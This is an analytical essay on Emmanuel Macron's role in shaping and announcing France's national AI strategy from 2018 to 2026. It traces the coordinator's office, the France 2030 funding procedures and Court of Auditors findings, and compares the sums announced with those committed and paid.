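# Emmanuel Macron's role in steering France's AI strategy

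## How a presidential announcement on AI becomes policy in France

Emmanuel Macron has been president of France since May 2017. He announced a national AI strategy in March 2018 and has presented most of the later changes to it himself, at the Élysée presidential palace, at VivaTech (an annual technology fair in Paris), and at the international AI summit that France hosted in February 2025. The strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mainly funded research. The second, from 2023 to 2025, was meant to spread AI through the economy and drew on France 2030, a €54 billion public investment plan he had announced in October 2021. A third phase began in February 2025. Macron's second term ends in May 2027, and the constitution bars him from a third consecutive term.

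How much credit or blame Macron deserves for the strategy's record is disputed. A government press file of February 2025, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle*, described the strategy as initiated and carried by the president since 2017, and placed France among the world's leaders in AI. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's independent public audit body, the Cour des comptes (Court of Auditors), credited the strategy with real gains in research and in the number of startups, but found that AI had not spread through French companies as promised and that the civil service lagged behind. In July 2026 Antoine Valentin, a deputy of the right-wing Union des droites pour la République, was harsher in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, which set the sums announced against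 the results and asked for an account of the first two phases, objective by objective. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of what a French president can order, who else has to sign, and how much of the announced money has been spent by a given date.

### What the president can decide

Under the constitution of 1958, the president appoints the prime minister, chairs the Council of Ministers (the weekly cabinet meeting) and signs the decrees it adopts. He also commands the armed forces and chairs the defence council, a small closed meeting of ministers and security chiefs, which discussed AI in October 2026. The prime minister directs the government, and under Article 20 the government, not the president, determines and conducts national policy. Parliament votes on the budget.

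In practice, a president with a loyal parliamentary majority sets the direction and leaves the prime minister to carry it out. Macron had such a majority until June 2022. Since then his prime ministers have governed without one, which makes it harder to fund presidential promises through the budget.

A presidential announcement on AI is a strong political instruction, but someone else has to turn it into a decision with legal effect. According to a January 2023 communiqué (info.gouv.fr, 2023), the General Secretariat for Investment runs France 2030 on the prime minister's behalf, through four public agencies and banks. The approval procedure that the Court of Auditors describes does not require the president's signature.

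Some announcements come from the prime minister instead of Macron. On 16 June 2026, Sébastien Lecornu promised another €655 million for AI and a conversational AI tool for a million public employees, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). A ministerial post has also had AI in its title since September 2024, first under the research minister and from that December under the economy minister. Anne Le Hénanff, the current minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, defended the government's strategy before the Senate on 4 November 2026, according to Molierac's *Souveraineté et emplois* (2026).

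### The national AI coordinator

The national AI coordinator is responsible for aligning the ministries' work. The coordinator was first based in the interministerial digital directorate, a service of the prime minister. In March 2020 the post moved to the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprises, which handles industrial policy. The Court of Auditors attributes the move to the needs of industry and the need to spread AI through the economy. The move probably made coordination harder, because a coordinator inside one ministry has to persuade the others without the prime minister's authority.

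According to the ministry's job advertisement, as summarised by the trade publication ActuIA in 2022, the coordinator draws up the strategy, gets its measures approved, oversees the 25 measures of the second phase and proposes spending jointly with the General Secretariat for Investment. The coordinator also advises on European AI regulation, answers auditors' questions and represents France abroad. The unit responsible for this work consisted of the coordinator, a deputy and interns.

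The coordinator's office had not grown by the time the Court of Auditors examined it in 2025. The auditors counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in running the strategy's first phase, some without clearly defined roles. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, took over the coordination of research in June 2019. The armed forces ministry continued to manage the defence part, about a quarter of the money. The coordinator was left mostly to chair committees and prepare files.

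Sources disagree about when the first coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, took up the post. The Court of Auditors dates his tenure from February 2018 to November 2019. But *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès* (2018), a notice from his old engineering school, Télécom Paris, reported on 25 September 2018 that Mahjoubi, then state secretary for digital affairs, had appointed him. September is the better date because the notice is contemporary and there was no strategy to coordinate until Macron announced it at the end of March. The Court, writing seven years later, may have counted preparatory work. Neither source cites an appointment order.

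The prime minister appointed Renaud Vedel national AI coordinator on 9 March 2020, about four months after Pailhès left, according to the Hôtel de Matignon's *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2020). Vedel was a senior civil servant who had coordinated AI at the interior ministry. He left on 13 July 2022 to become chief of staff to Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs. ActuIA reported that the economy ministry advertised the post as vacant from 1 October. A successor came only on 26 January 2023, when Barrot, research minister Sylvie Retailleau and France 2030 head Bruno Bonnell announced the appointment of Guillaume Avrin, an engineer who had led AI evaluation at the national metrology laboratory. In the official statements on Vedel and Avrin, Macron appears only as the man who launched the strategy.

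The last gap between coordinators was the longest. Avrin stayed until June 2025 and then joined a startup, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*. Valentin writes that Avrin left in July 2025, that a successor, whom he does not name, arrived in March 2026, and that nobody steered the strategy in the eight months between. He attributes this finding to the auditors' report of November 2025, but that report came out four months before the successor arrived, so the attribution cannot be right. His dates are plausible, but his question is the only source for them.

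The deputy coordinator's post was also vacant for a time. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, the Direction générale des entreprises advertised the vacancy in *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) and took applications until the end of May. Together, the three gaps left France without a coordinator for well over a year of the seven and a half between September 2018 and March 2026.

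The Court of Auditors addressed this weakness in the first of its ten recommendations, which asked the prime minister, the economy and research ministries, and Inria to create a dedicated general secretariat for AI by the end of 2025. In French administration, a general secretariat is a permanent staff that usually works across ministries, often under the prime minister. The General Secretariat for Investment is one example.

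As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the government created it. According to Valentin, the government refilled the coordinator's post instead, and in July 2026 he was still asking what would keep the strategy on course if that post became vacant again. The Council for AI and Digital Affairs (CIANum) is a separate, independent body that studies questions for the minister. It does not run programmes or settle disputes between ministries. A decree gave it its present form in September 2025, before the auditors' report.

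### From the announcement to the payment

A measure financed by France 2030 goes through roughly these steps, on the Court of Auditors' description:

1. The president, the prime minister or a minister announces the measure, usually with a sum attached.
2. An operator publishes a call for projects. For research and training this is usually the National Research Agency (ANR); for companies it is usually Bpifrance, the public investment bank.
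3. The operator assesses the applications. The ANR convenes an international jury and proposes a list of winners to the prime minister. Bpifrance follows similar steps without outside experts.
4. The coordinator's strategic committee, which meets monthly, prepares the administrations' common position. The file then goes to a monthly committee of the ministries that deal with France 2030's digital spending.
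5. The General Secretariat for Investment signs a formal investment decision. Above €15 million, the executive committee of France 2030, made up of the heads of the ministry departments concerned, must approve it and the prime minister must agree. This stage alone takes several months.
6. The operator signs a contract with the winner, pays the money out and follows the work. The ANR also has independent experts review results while a programme is running.

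The €15 million threshold is low for a national programme. The nine AI Clusters, which are university centres for AI research and training, form the largest item of the second phase, and even the smallest received €20 million. Measures big enough for a presidential speech therefore also need the prime minister's agreement.

The auditors found that a president's backing can delay a project. They attributed long delays, up to three years for the AI Clusters, partly to the complexity of France 2030 and partly to the wait for political confirmation at annual events such as VivaTech. Applicants and assessors also used some of the time to improve projects by sending them back and forth.

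Public money passes through three stages, which official texts often fail to distinguish. The state programs money by setting it aside in a plan, commits it by legally promising it to a recipient, and pays it by transferring it. The second phase of the strategy shows how much these amounts can differ. The sums below come from the Court of Auditors, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Stage | Sum | Share of the state funding announced |
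|---|---|---|
| Announced in November 2021 | €1.5 billion | 100% |
| Programmed in the end | €1,055 million | 70% |
| Committed by 30 June 2025 | €830 million | 55% |
| Paid by 30 June 2025 | €289 million | 19% |

The auditors' summary gives a spending rate of 35 percent, calculated as payments divided by commitments. But by the middle of the phase's last year, less than a fifth of the money the government announced had reached recipients.

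Sources give different figures for the funding announced. The auditors put the total at €2.1 billion, of which the state was to pay €1.5 billion. The communiqué on Avrin's appointment gave a figure of €2.2 billion, while ActuIA reported €1.2 billion in national public funding.

### What to ask of each announcement

The most basic thing to check about a presidential announcement is who pays. The €655 million of June 2026 is public money from France 2030. The €109 billion announced at the Paris summit consists of pledges, in which companies and funds state an intention to invest. A pledge is neither public spending nor a binding contract, and a president can announce one even with no public money to commit. Valentin's question lists the two sums together as though they were the same kind of funding.

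An announcement may also include public money that was already planned. Among the third-phase measures that the Court of Auditors lists, €100 million for cloud services and €70 million for computing capacity were already in the government's separate cloud strategy. Another €40 million, for university chairs, had been carried over from the second phase. A listener could easily have taken this €210 million for new funding.

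The figures for what the state then committed and paid are fairly good for the second phase, because all the money came from one plan. They are weak for the first phase, which drew on several older funds. When the auditors asked for the first-phase accounts, the administrations in charge had great difficulty reconstructing them, so the totals are approximations.

The strategy's results are harder to measure than its payments. The government launched the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first, and settled on its four main indicators only in 2024. Official speeches cite international rankings instead, but these are a poor substitute for an evaluation. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, when the state had not yet paid out most of the second phase's money. Earlier spending, private investment and the success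 of a few companies may all have contributed more to the rise than the second phase did.

Macron can announce a measure that he did not initiate. He may well have made the final decision to create the research programme agencies, which each coordinate public research in a given field, but he did not start the project. According to a finance committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the idea came from a report that Professor Philippe Gillet gave the government in June 2023. Macron announced the agencies that December, and the government launched seven of them in early 2024. The Court of Auditors notes that Inria's agency for digital research had been in preparation since 2021, before Gillet's report.

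The origin of the third phase is similarly unclear. According to the introduction of the auditors' report, the president announced it at the Paris summit. A later chapter traces it to the interministerial committee of 6 February 2025, a meeting of ministers held days before the summit. The fact that Macron announced a policy is therefore weak evidence that he decided on it. Better evidence would be a power that belongs to him alone, such as chairing the defence council, or a documented case in which he chose between options or overruled a minister.

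## The 2018 Collège de France speech and what was carried out

The strategy that Macron announced in March 2018 began in September 2017, when his prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani to work out what France should do about AI. Villani was a prominent mathematician who sat in parliament for Macron's party. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) finished their report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"), six months later. The work took two months longer than planned, and Villani told parliament that his team used the time to work closely with the government before the announcement, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018). His team and the ministries had therefore probably settled much of the strategy before Macron spoke.

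Macron seems to have chosen the priorities. Bertrand Pailhès, the first national AI coordinator, told parliament in September 2019 that the president had drawn the strategic priorities from Villani's report. Pailhès described his own job as carrying out the speech (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). This is fairly direct testimony, but Pailhès needed the president's authority to get the ministries to act and had reason to stress it.

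### What Macron announced

Macron spoke on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France, a research and teaching institution in Paris, at the end of a day of debates with guests such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He wanted to attract French and foreign talent in a field that American and Chinese players dominated, according to the Inquirer's *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018). He told the audience that the AI revolution was "happening right now", not in 50 or 60 years, as quoted in Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*.

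The Connexion reported that Samsung, Fujitsu, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that announced plans for AI research offices in France on the day of the speech. Villani welcomed the investment as a sign that France counted. But a week later he warned parliament that these laboratories would absorb French researchers unless public research offered better conditions.

Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, the Collège de France's account of the day, gives Macron's four lines of action:

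- strengthen research and training, above all by keeping and attracting talent;
- open up data, so that French AI champions could emerge or grow;
- fund projects, French and European, in sectors from health to mobility;
- set the terms of a political and ethical debate about AI.

Macron promised more than €1.5 billion over his five-year term. Nearly €400 million of it would come from the new Fund for Innovation and Industry and pay for innovation challenges and calls for projects. Inria would coordinate a national research programme built around four or five university institutes. He also promised individual chairs for leading researchers, twice as much AI training capacity in higher education, and an international body of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

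Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* adds €500 million of private funding to the total. That amount cannot be checked, because the Court of Auditors found that the private sums announced for the first phase were not based on a rigorous method, and it could not establish a reliable figure itself.

Macron explained his reasons in an interview with the American magazine *Wired*, summarised in Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018). He described AI as a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China, and as a technology that could "totally dismantle our national cohesion". He said medical records, for example, could transform health care, but private companies could also abuse them. Because Europe differed from its rivals on values such as privacy, he wanted France to develop its own approach, mixing mathematics with social science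 and philosophy. His reason for stressing ethics was also partly political, as he thought people would eventually reject the innovation if the state did not deal with bias from the start.

In the same interview, Macron said success would mean that France had the leading AI ecosystem in Europe, in fields including defence, health care and finance, and that a majority of French people understood and endorsed the change.

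### What he took from Villani's report

Macron adopted the Villani report's research proposals almost in full. Villani had asked for four to six research centres, and Macron announced four or five. The report hinted that Inria should lead the network, and the government chose Inria. The ideas for a coordinator working across ministries and a supercomputer for AI also came from the report. *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, a summary by Besse, Garivier and colleagues, lists the supercomputer among the report's proposals.

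Villani's team proposed doubling salaries at the start of a research career, but the government didn't adopt the proposal. Its programme for attracting talent, set out that November, consisted of 40 chairs and more doctoral funding, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018). The lack of higher starting salaries mattered later, when France tried to recruit abroad.

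On data, Villani and Macron differed mainly in emphasis. Villani wanted the state to push companies and public bodies to share data in health, mobility, the environment and defence, because he thought they would not do so unprompted. Macron presented open data as a way to produce French champions. The Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018) was less favourable to champions, and argued that France and Europe would not necessarily find their place through a "European Google".

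Macron gave less room to Villani's social proposals. Jobs, the environment and inclusion each had their own part in the report, but none was among the four lines of the speech. Villani called the part on jobs the vaguest, because economists disagreed so widely about the future of work. On ethics, he proposed an independent national committee like the one France already had for bioethics. Macron instead spoke of an international body, and a week after the speech the government had not decided what form a national committee would take.

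Critics at the time thought both the report and the speech contained too little about business. Ezratty, who reviewed the report on his blog, noted that the mission's interim paper of December 2017 had put an ambitious industrial policy first, but that the final version offered little on it. Besse and his colleagues quoted a warning from Antoine Petit, the head of the national research centre CNRS, that France should not specialise in AI ethics while the United States and China did business. Later spending partly confirmed these concerns.

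### Where the €1.5 billion went

The Court of Auditors reconstructed how much the state first planned to spend on each part of the strategy and how much it finally committed. All figures are approximate, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Part of the strategy | Programmed (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Change (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | +143 |
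| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | −44 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | +50 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 | −276 |
| Higher education below the doctorate | 128 | 0 | −128 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 | −255 |

The state committed about 83 percent of what it had programmed, but it spent the money on a different strategy from the one in the speech. Research's share of the total rose from 29 to 46 percent, while the share for the economy fell from 26 to 9 percent.

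The €390 million for the economy is probably the "nearly €400 million" of innovation funding that Macron announced, and the state committed less than a third of it. The main instruments for this funding were the "grand challenges", large programmes that each targeted a single technical problem. The government launched two in July 2018, one on making AI systems reliable enough to certify and one on medical diagnosis, each with about €30 million over three years.

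The state made the least progress on the promise to double training capacity. In September 2019 Pailhès told parliament that there was preparatory work on training but no complete action plan. The state never carried out the higher-education part of the first phase, although the new research institutes did some teaching. It also cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital technology and education, after more than two years of work and after the prime minister had announced its launch.

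Much of the growth in research spending may have come from outside the president's plan, rather than from a change of priorities. Two networks of institutes that do research with companies spent about €160 million, which was four times the 2018 forecast and went almost entirely to AI. That implies a forecast of about €40 million, so the overrun of roughly €120 million would account for most of the €143 million increase.

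The government took most of the first-phase money from existing sources, redirecting credits within ministry budgets and drawing on funds it had already set up for investment, innovation, skills and public service reform. This allowed it to announce the strategy and start it quickly, without creating new instruments. Pailhès described the €1.5 billion to parliament as the additional effort linked to the strategy. It may have been additional for AI, but most of it was not additional public spending.

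The speed made the spending hard to count. A general fund for public-sector reform, for example, pays for many projects that use some AI, and someone has to decide how much of each project to count as AI spending. According to the Court of Auditors, this was the main source of the gaps between its figures and the government's. The official total also changed with each political announcement. In 2019 Pailhès told parliament that about €700 million was for research and €290 million for the economy, far from the auditors' starting figures. Either the government had begun to shift money within eighteen months of the speech, or it was counting differently.

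At first, Pailhès kept an up-to-date record of the measures in a colour-coded spreadsheet of some sixty lines, which Villani described to parliament. By April 2023, when the auditors evaluated the research part of the strategy, the administrations had gradually stopped tracking the indicators and had not replaced them.

### Institutes, chairs and a supercomputer

The main result of the speech was the four interdisciplinary institutes of artificial intelligence (3IA), in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse. An international jury chose them in April 2019. The state signed agreements with them in the summer of 2020, and they did not start work in earnest until 2021. The government set aside €100 million for them and expected partners to bring the total to €300 million.

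The four institutes have 150 chairs, which are funded research positions: 48 in Paris, 47 in Nice, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. Inria estimates that in four years the network brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinated the programme, so these estimates are not independent. The state also funded 43 chairs outside the institutes, three more than planned.

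The Court of Auditors criticized the jury for giving more weight to the written proposals than to the strength of the universities behind them, which led it to turn down Paris-Saclay, one of the country's main research universities. The institutes also started so late that they risked following research plans that the technology had overtaken. Their long-term funding stayed uncertain until they became AI Clusters in the second phase.

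France recruited few researchers from abroad, although attracting the best in the world was a stated aim of the speech. Only 8 percent of the institutes' chairs, about a dozen, were international. Pailhès had given parliament a likely reason in 2019, which was that a chair was worth between €250,000 and €1 million, while the biggest names in the field could get €5 million to €20 million in the United States or Canada. Some of those involved later told the auditors that salaries were unattractive and that newcomers got no help in settling. Doubling early-career pay, as Villani proposed, would not have attracted the biggest names, but it might have helped recruit younger researchers.

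The Jean Zay supercomputer did better. It opened near Paris in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations a second. The American machine Summit had 200 petaflops, and Swiss and Italian machines were also ahead. The state had expanded Jean Zay to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but demand still exceeded supply after each extension. Researchers who publish their work openly can use it for little or nothing. Facebook promised $3 million towards computing power for AI, although the strategy was meant to reduce dependence on American companies.

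Outside research, the strategy produced fewer results. A call for projects supported 46 uses of AI in public services, such as detecting fake online reviews and removing names from court rulings. The auditors found them interesting but isolated. In 2023, the armed forces ministry began running a first data-processing platform for military intelligence. Macron had told *Wired* that he was "dead against" letting AI decide to kill. In January 2020, the ministry set up an ethics committee, which gave an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons the following year.

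The Court of Auditors estimated that about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely undone in 2025, near the end of the second phase. The estimate is unlikely to overstate how much was left undone, because it relied partly on information from the national AI coordinator, whose office had an interest in a good result.

In 2023 the same auditors had credited the strategy with sending a strong political signal and preventing French research from falling behind. The first claim is credible. The CNRS, Inria and the atomic energy commission CEA all expanded their AI work well beyond what the strategy paid for, which suggests they took the signal seriously. The second claim is harder to establish, because AI research was growing in many countries and nobody knows how France would have done without a strategy. The institutes cannot have contributed much before 2021. The criticism rests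 on measurable shortfalls, with no money for training below the doctorate and less than a third of the planned support for the economy.

The record is mixed by Macron's own two tests. The auditors placed France ahead of other European countries in 2025, though the second phase and private companies also contributed to that. They found that neither phase had made the general public a priority, so little policy has supported his hope of winning over a majority of the French.

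### The international panel of experts

Macron called his proposal "a GIEC of artificial intelligence", using the French acronym for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. He wanted independent experts from around the world to measure scientific developments and organise democratic debate about them. Unlike the domestic measures, the proposal depended on other governments, and a president can pursue it himself.

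Macron pursued this through the G7 group of large democracies. On 12 November 2018 he repeated his wish, this time for an "international study group" on the ethical, technological and scientific questions AI raised. By then France had begun joint work with Canada, which chaired the G7 that year, and France planned to continue it when it took over the chair in 2019.

The result was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, delivered to its Montreal summit in December 2020, Macron (2020) described it as an initiative he had launched with the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The proposal therefore survived, and Macron can claim more credit for it than for most of the strategy. But the partnership, made up of member governments with experts attached, is a looser arrangement than the independent scientific authority he had described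 at the Collège de France.

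## Announcements at VivaTech and the Élysée, and the coordinator's agenda

The government launched the second phase of the strategy on 8 November 2021, a few weeks after Macron presented France 2030. Its three aims were to train specialists and strengthen research, to spread AI through the economy, and to develop AI that is trustworthy, energy-efficient and able to run inside machines such as cars ("embedded" AI). France 2030's press release *Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023) gave a total of nearly €2.2 billion, but the amounts it listed, €1.5 billion of public money and €506 million of private co-financing, add up to almost €200 million less.

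Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, was not among the aims. The Court of Auditors notes that scientists did not identify it as a priority even in a broad consultation for a research programme designed from the end of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later. At the start of 2023, France had only one company working on such models.

### Generative AI at VivaTech in June 2023

Guillaume Avrin became national AI coordinator in January 2023 and almost immediately had to revise the strategy he inherited. The auditors found that he reacted quickly. He met the field's main founders, often before they had set up their companies or decided to base them in France, and generative AI became a fourth priority of the phase.

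Macron gave the new priority its public launch at VivaTech in June 2023. His main announcements were:

- €500 million for five to ten AI Clusters, with the aim of keeping at least three French institutions among the world's top 50 universities for AI;
- an extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer;
- €40 million for "digital commons", such as open training data and pre-trained models that anyone can use;
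- €25 million for IA Booster, a scheme to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI;
- an international competition between teams working on general-purpose AI.

The state later raised the funding for digital commons to €58 million and committed all of it, but had paid out only €9 million by June 2025. The auditors still credit the scheme with helping French companies raise money and encouraging open models, especially for images.

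The state cut IA Booster's budget to €10 million in the same year that Macron announced €25 million for it. About 700 companies began a paid study of how they could use AI, and some 120 continued to a detailed plan. A last stage, which would have helped companies test a system, never started because there was too little money. The coordinator's office itself considered the scheme's impact limited.

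The competition may never have taken place. In June 2023 the government promised details within weeks, but eleven months later it presented the competition again as a new measure. It does not appear in the auditors' list of what the second phase funded.

### The Élysée meeting of 21 May 2024

In 2024, Macron made his main announcements at the Élysée during the week of VivaTech, to an audience of technology executives, politicians and European commissioners. He told them that France and Europe faced "an existential battle" over AI (Davies, 2024, *Macron announces new investments in tech*). He named five fields of action: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

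The most concrete measures concerned talent. Macron announced the nine AI Clusters, and France 2030's *L'IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d'innovation* (2024) lists the state grant for each. Paris Sciences et Lettres received €75 million, Grenoble and the Institut Polytechnique de Paris €70 million each, Sorbonne University €35 million and Lorraine, with Strasbourg, €30 million. Paris-Saclay, Toulouse, Nice and Rennes received €20 million each.

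Only two of these centres, the Lorraine and Rennes clusters, were new. Four were the 3IA institutes of the first phase, and three others had developed without the 3IA label, among them Paris-Saclay, which the first-phase jury had rejected. Companies contributed more than the state had expected. The call for projects required private co-financing of at least 20 percent, and every cluster except Toulouse exceeded that, with Paris-Saclay and Nice above 200 percent.

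Macron also announced new research chairs attached to the clusters, a programme later called AI Faculty France. The state would fund a chair only if the university created a permanent post. This condition addressed the clusters' main weakness. According to the auditors, cluster grants mostly pay for temporary contracts, which makes it hard to recruit the senior staff needed for lasting courses.

The clusters aim to increase the number of people they train from 39,200 in 2023 to 101,600 in 2030, according to an objective the auditors took from the National Research Agency (ANR). Davies described the target as 40,000 to 100,000 people a year, which is better read as an increase from the lower number to the higher one. Bachelor's and master's students account for nearly four-fifths of the 62,400 extra places, and doctoral students for only 1,400. The ANR planned to measure the first results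 in 2026.

Macron promised a new investment fund of a "significant" size, with the state providing a quarter of the money, but Davies gives no amount. No such fund appears among the second-phase measures. Macron also promised €10 million for public debates and "cafés" on AI, and a Franco-German initiative that he did not describe.

Some of what the government called new that week was already public. According to the auditors, a European centre for generative AI in European languages was first announced in February 2024, and a €27 million scheme to speed up companies' use of generative AI was first announced in April. The state did not award the €27 million until the summer of 2025.

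### The figures for the clusters and for AI as a whole

Sources give four different sums for the clusters. The state originally allocated €450 million over seven years, then reduced this to €360 million over five. The auditors link the cut to pressure on the France 2030 budget and the need to fund generative AI. Average annual funding rose from about €64 million to €72 million, but universities would receive it for two fewer years. The auditors also found that the renegotiation disrupted the selection and narrowed the projects' scope.

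The €500 million that Macron announced at VivaTech in 2023 is harder to explain. The France 2030 release calls it both the scheme's endowment and the "total investment", so it may include money from outside the original allocation or may be €450 million rounded up.

The €400 million that Davies reported in May 2024 is probably the €360 million for the clusters plus €40 million for the chairs. The two amounts add up exactly, Macron announced both at the same meeting, and the chairs were meant for the same universities. But no official document breaks the total down this way, and the figure may be rounded.

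The gap is larger between the "nearly €2.5 billion" of France 2030 money that Macron said he was devoting to AI and the €1,055 million programmed for the second phase. He most likely counted AI projects throughout France 2030, including those in its plans for electronics, cloud computing and health. The General Secretariat for Investment has a programme to coordinate this wider spending. The auditors report that, by the secretariat's broader method of counting, the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, so €2.5 billion some seven months earlier is plausible.

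The two phases of the strategy also add up to roughly €2.5 billion, but the first phase drew on older funds, and the France 2030 release attributes the whole amount to France 2030. Either way, a listener in May 2024 could not have known that the strategy's second phase had less than half that sum.

### Three measures from announcement to payment

Macron presented the extension of Jean Zay, the AI Clusters and the new chairs with similar confidence, but the state treated them differently. The dates and sums come from the auditors, and payments are counted up to 30 June 2025.

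| Measure | First announced | First money committed | Programmed (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Paid (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay extension | June 2023 | December 2023 | 40 | 40 | 39.6 |
| AI Clusters | November 2021 | November 2024 | 360 | 360 | 61.2 |
| Chairs | May 2024 | None | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer was the easiest announcement to carry out, because the machine, its site and its operators already existed and the state only had to buy equipment. The extension more than tripled capacity, from 37 to 126 petaflops, without interrupting the service. Researchers still ask for more than five times the computing time available. Jean Zay's much larger successor, which the government promised for 2025 when Macron spoke at VivaTech in 2023, was due for completion by the end of 2026.

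The state's payments to the clusters were low but slightly ahead of an even schedule. The grants cover five years, and the state had paid 17 percent of the money within about eight months of the first commitment. Nearly all the delay came before that commitment. Nineteen months passed between the government's first announcement and the opening of applications at VivaTech in June 2023. Macron named the winners eleven months later, and the state took another six months to commit any money.

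The auditors write that the money came two years after the candidates submitted their bids. That figure seems too high, because the France 2030 release gives application deadlines between July and November 2023, and the wait after the last deadline was about one year.

The chairs made no progress during the second phase. By mid-2025 the state had not chosen an agency to run them, and it moved them to the third phase as part of Choose France for Science, a programme to attract researchers. Universities therefore received grants that mostly pay temporary staff, but not the chairs that would have pushed them to create permanent posts.

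### How far Macron set the coordinator's agenda

Macron's influence is clearest in the timing. Applications for the clusters opened at one VivaTech, and he named the winners in the week of the next. This fits the auditors' finding that officials held measures back for political confirmation at such events. But the longest wait came before applications opened, and other factors contributed to it. The coordinator's post was vacant from July 2022 to January 2023, and budget cuts forced the administration to rework the phase in 2023. Careful selection caused part of the later delay.

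His attention may also have sped up some measures. Seven measures that the government first announced in November 2021 took between 13 and 36 months to receive their first funding. The Jean Zay extension and the digital commons, which Macron announced at VivaTech in 2023, took six and twelve months respectively. This is weak evidence, since buying computer equipment is simpler than choosing between universities, and the later measures were not affected by the budget cuts halfway through. The wait for VivaTech was probably not the main reason for the slow start, because programmes that did not depend on the fair were also late.

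The coordinator seems to have taken the lead on generative AI. The auditors date his change of direction to early 2023, months before Macron's speech in June. The Élysée may have asked for the change privately, but nothing in their account suggests it. Macron's contribution was to publicize the new priority and attach funding figures to it.

The evidence from the budget is more ambiguous. The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, but about two-thirds of its money went to research and higher education and 1 percent to adoption by companies.

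| Priority | Programmed (€ million) | Share of total | Paid by 30 June 2025 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 65% | 136 |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | 221 | 21% | 95 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 13% | 50 |
| Adoption by companies | 10 | 1% | 8 |
| Total | 1,055 | 100% | 289 |

This split resembles the emphasis in Macron's speeches. The auditors observe that France's leaders talked more about excellence in research and startups than about how AI would disrupt the economy and society. But the split does not follow his announcements closely, since he had promised IA Booster two and a half times what it received. The auditors give two reasons for the low figure, neither of which implies that the president intervened: France 2030 is designed to support suppliers of technology rather than buyers, and officials thought that investing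 in leading startups would do more to spread AI. The 1 percent also somewhat understates the effort, because training and better French products should help companies adopt AI too.

In 2025 politics had a more direct effect on the strategy's content. The auditors list announcements around the Paris summit in February, at the Choose France investment event in May, at VivaTech in June and in the government's *Osez l'IA* ("Dare AI") plan in July. Each one changed the strategy's direction and redefined its main programmes. The coordinator had to adjust repeatedly, and Avrin left the post partway through. Macron was not responsible for every change, though. *Osez l'IA*, which did the most to correct the strategy's neglect of AI adoption, came from the economy ministry.

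The evidence suggests that Macron's calendar affected when the coordinator's measures could go ahead, and that his choice of themes affected which measures got attention. The contents of the second phase depended more on budget decisions, the rules of France 2030 and the coordinator's own judgement.

### Sovereignty and European preference

Macron's theme at VivaTech in June 2025 was sovereignty, meaning that France and Europe should be able to develop and run AI without depending on the United States or China. Little new public money accompanied it. The auditors list third-phase funding for cloud services, computing, research chairs and chips, but only the €25 million for chips and related software was new.

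*Osez l'IA* followed in July and focused on demand. The goal is for all large French groups, 80 percent of small and medium-sized companies and half of the smallest firms to use AI by 2030. The state would pay 40 percent of the cost of studies like those of IA Booster, recruit 300 "AI ambassadors" and put €100 million into ambitious projects between public laboratories and companies. These measures are hard to attribute to Macron's case for sovereignty, since companies that use American software also count toward the adoption targets.

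The argument became more urgent in June 2026, when the United States tightened access to the American company Anthropic's most advanced models days before VivaTech opened (Stanciuc, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, 2026). Macron visited the fair on 18 June and toured the Indian stand with Prime Minister Narendra Modi (Élysée, *Déplacement au salon VivaTechnology*, 2026).

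In a speech for VivaTech's tenth anniversary, Macron called on Europeans to support open-source software and to "prefer European tech". He warned that they would otherwise be consumers of technology made by others, according to Lellouche's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (2026). The day before his visit, Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported similar calls.

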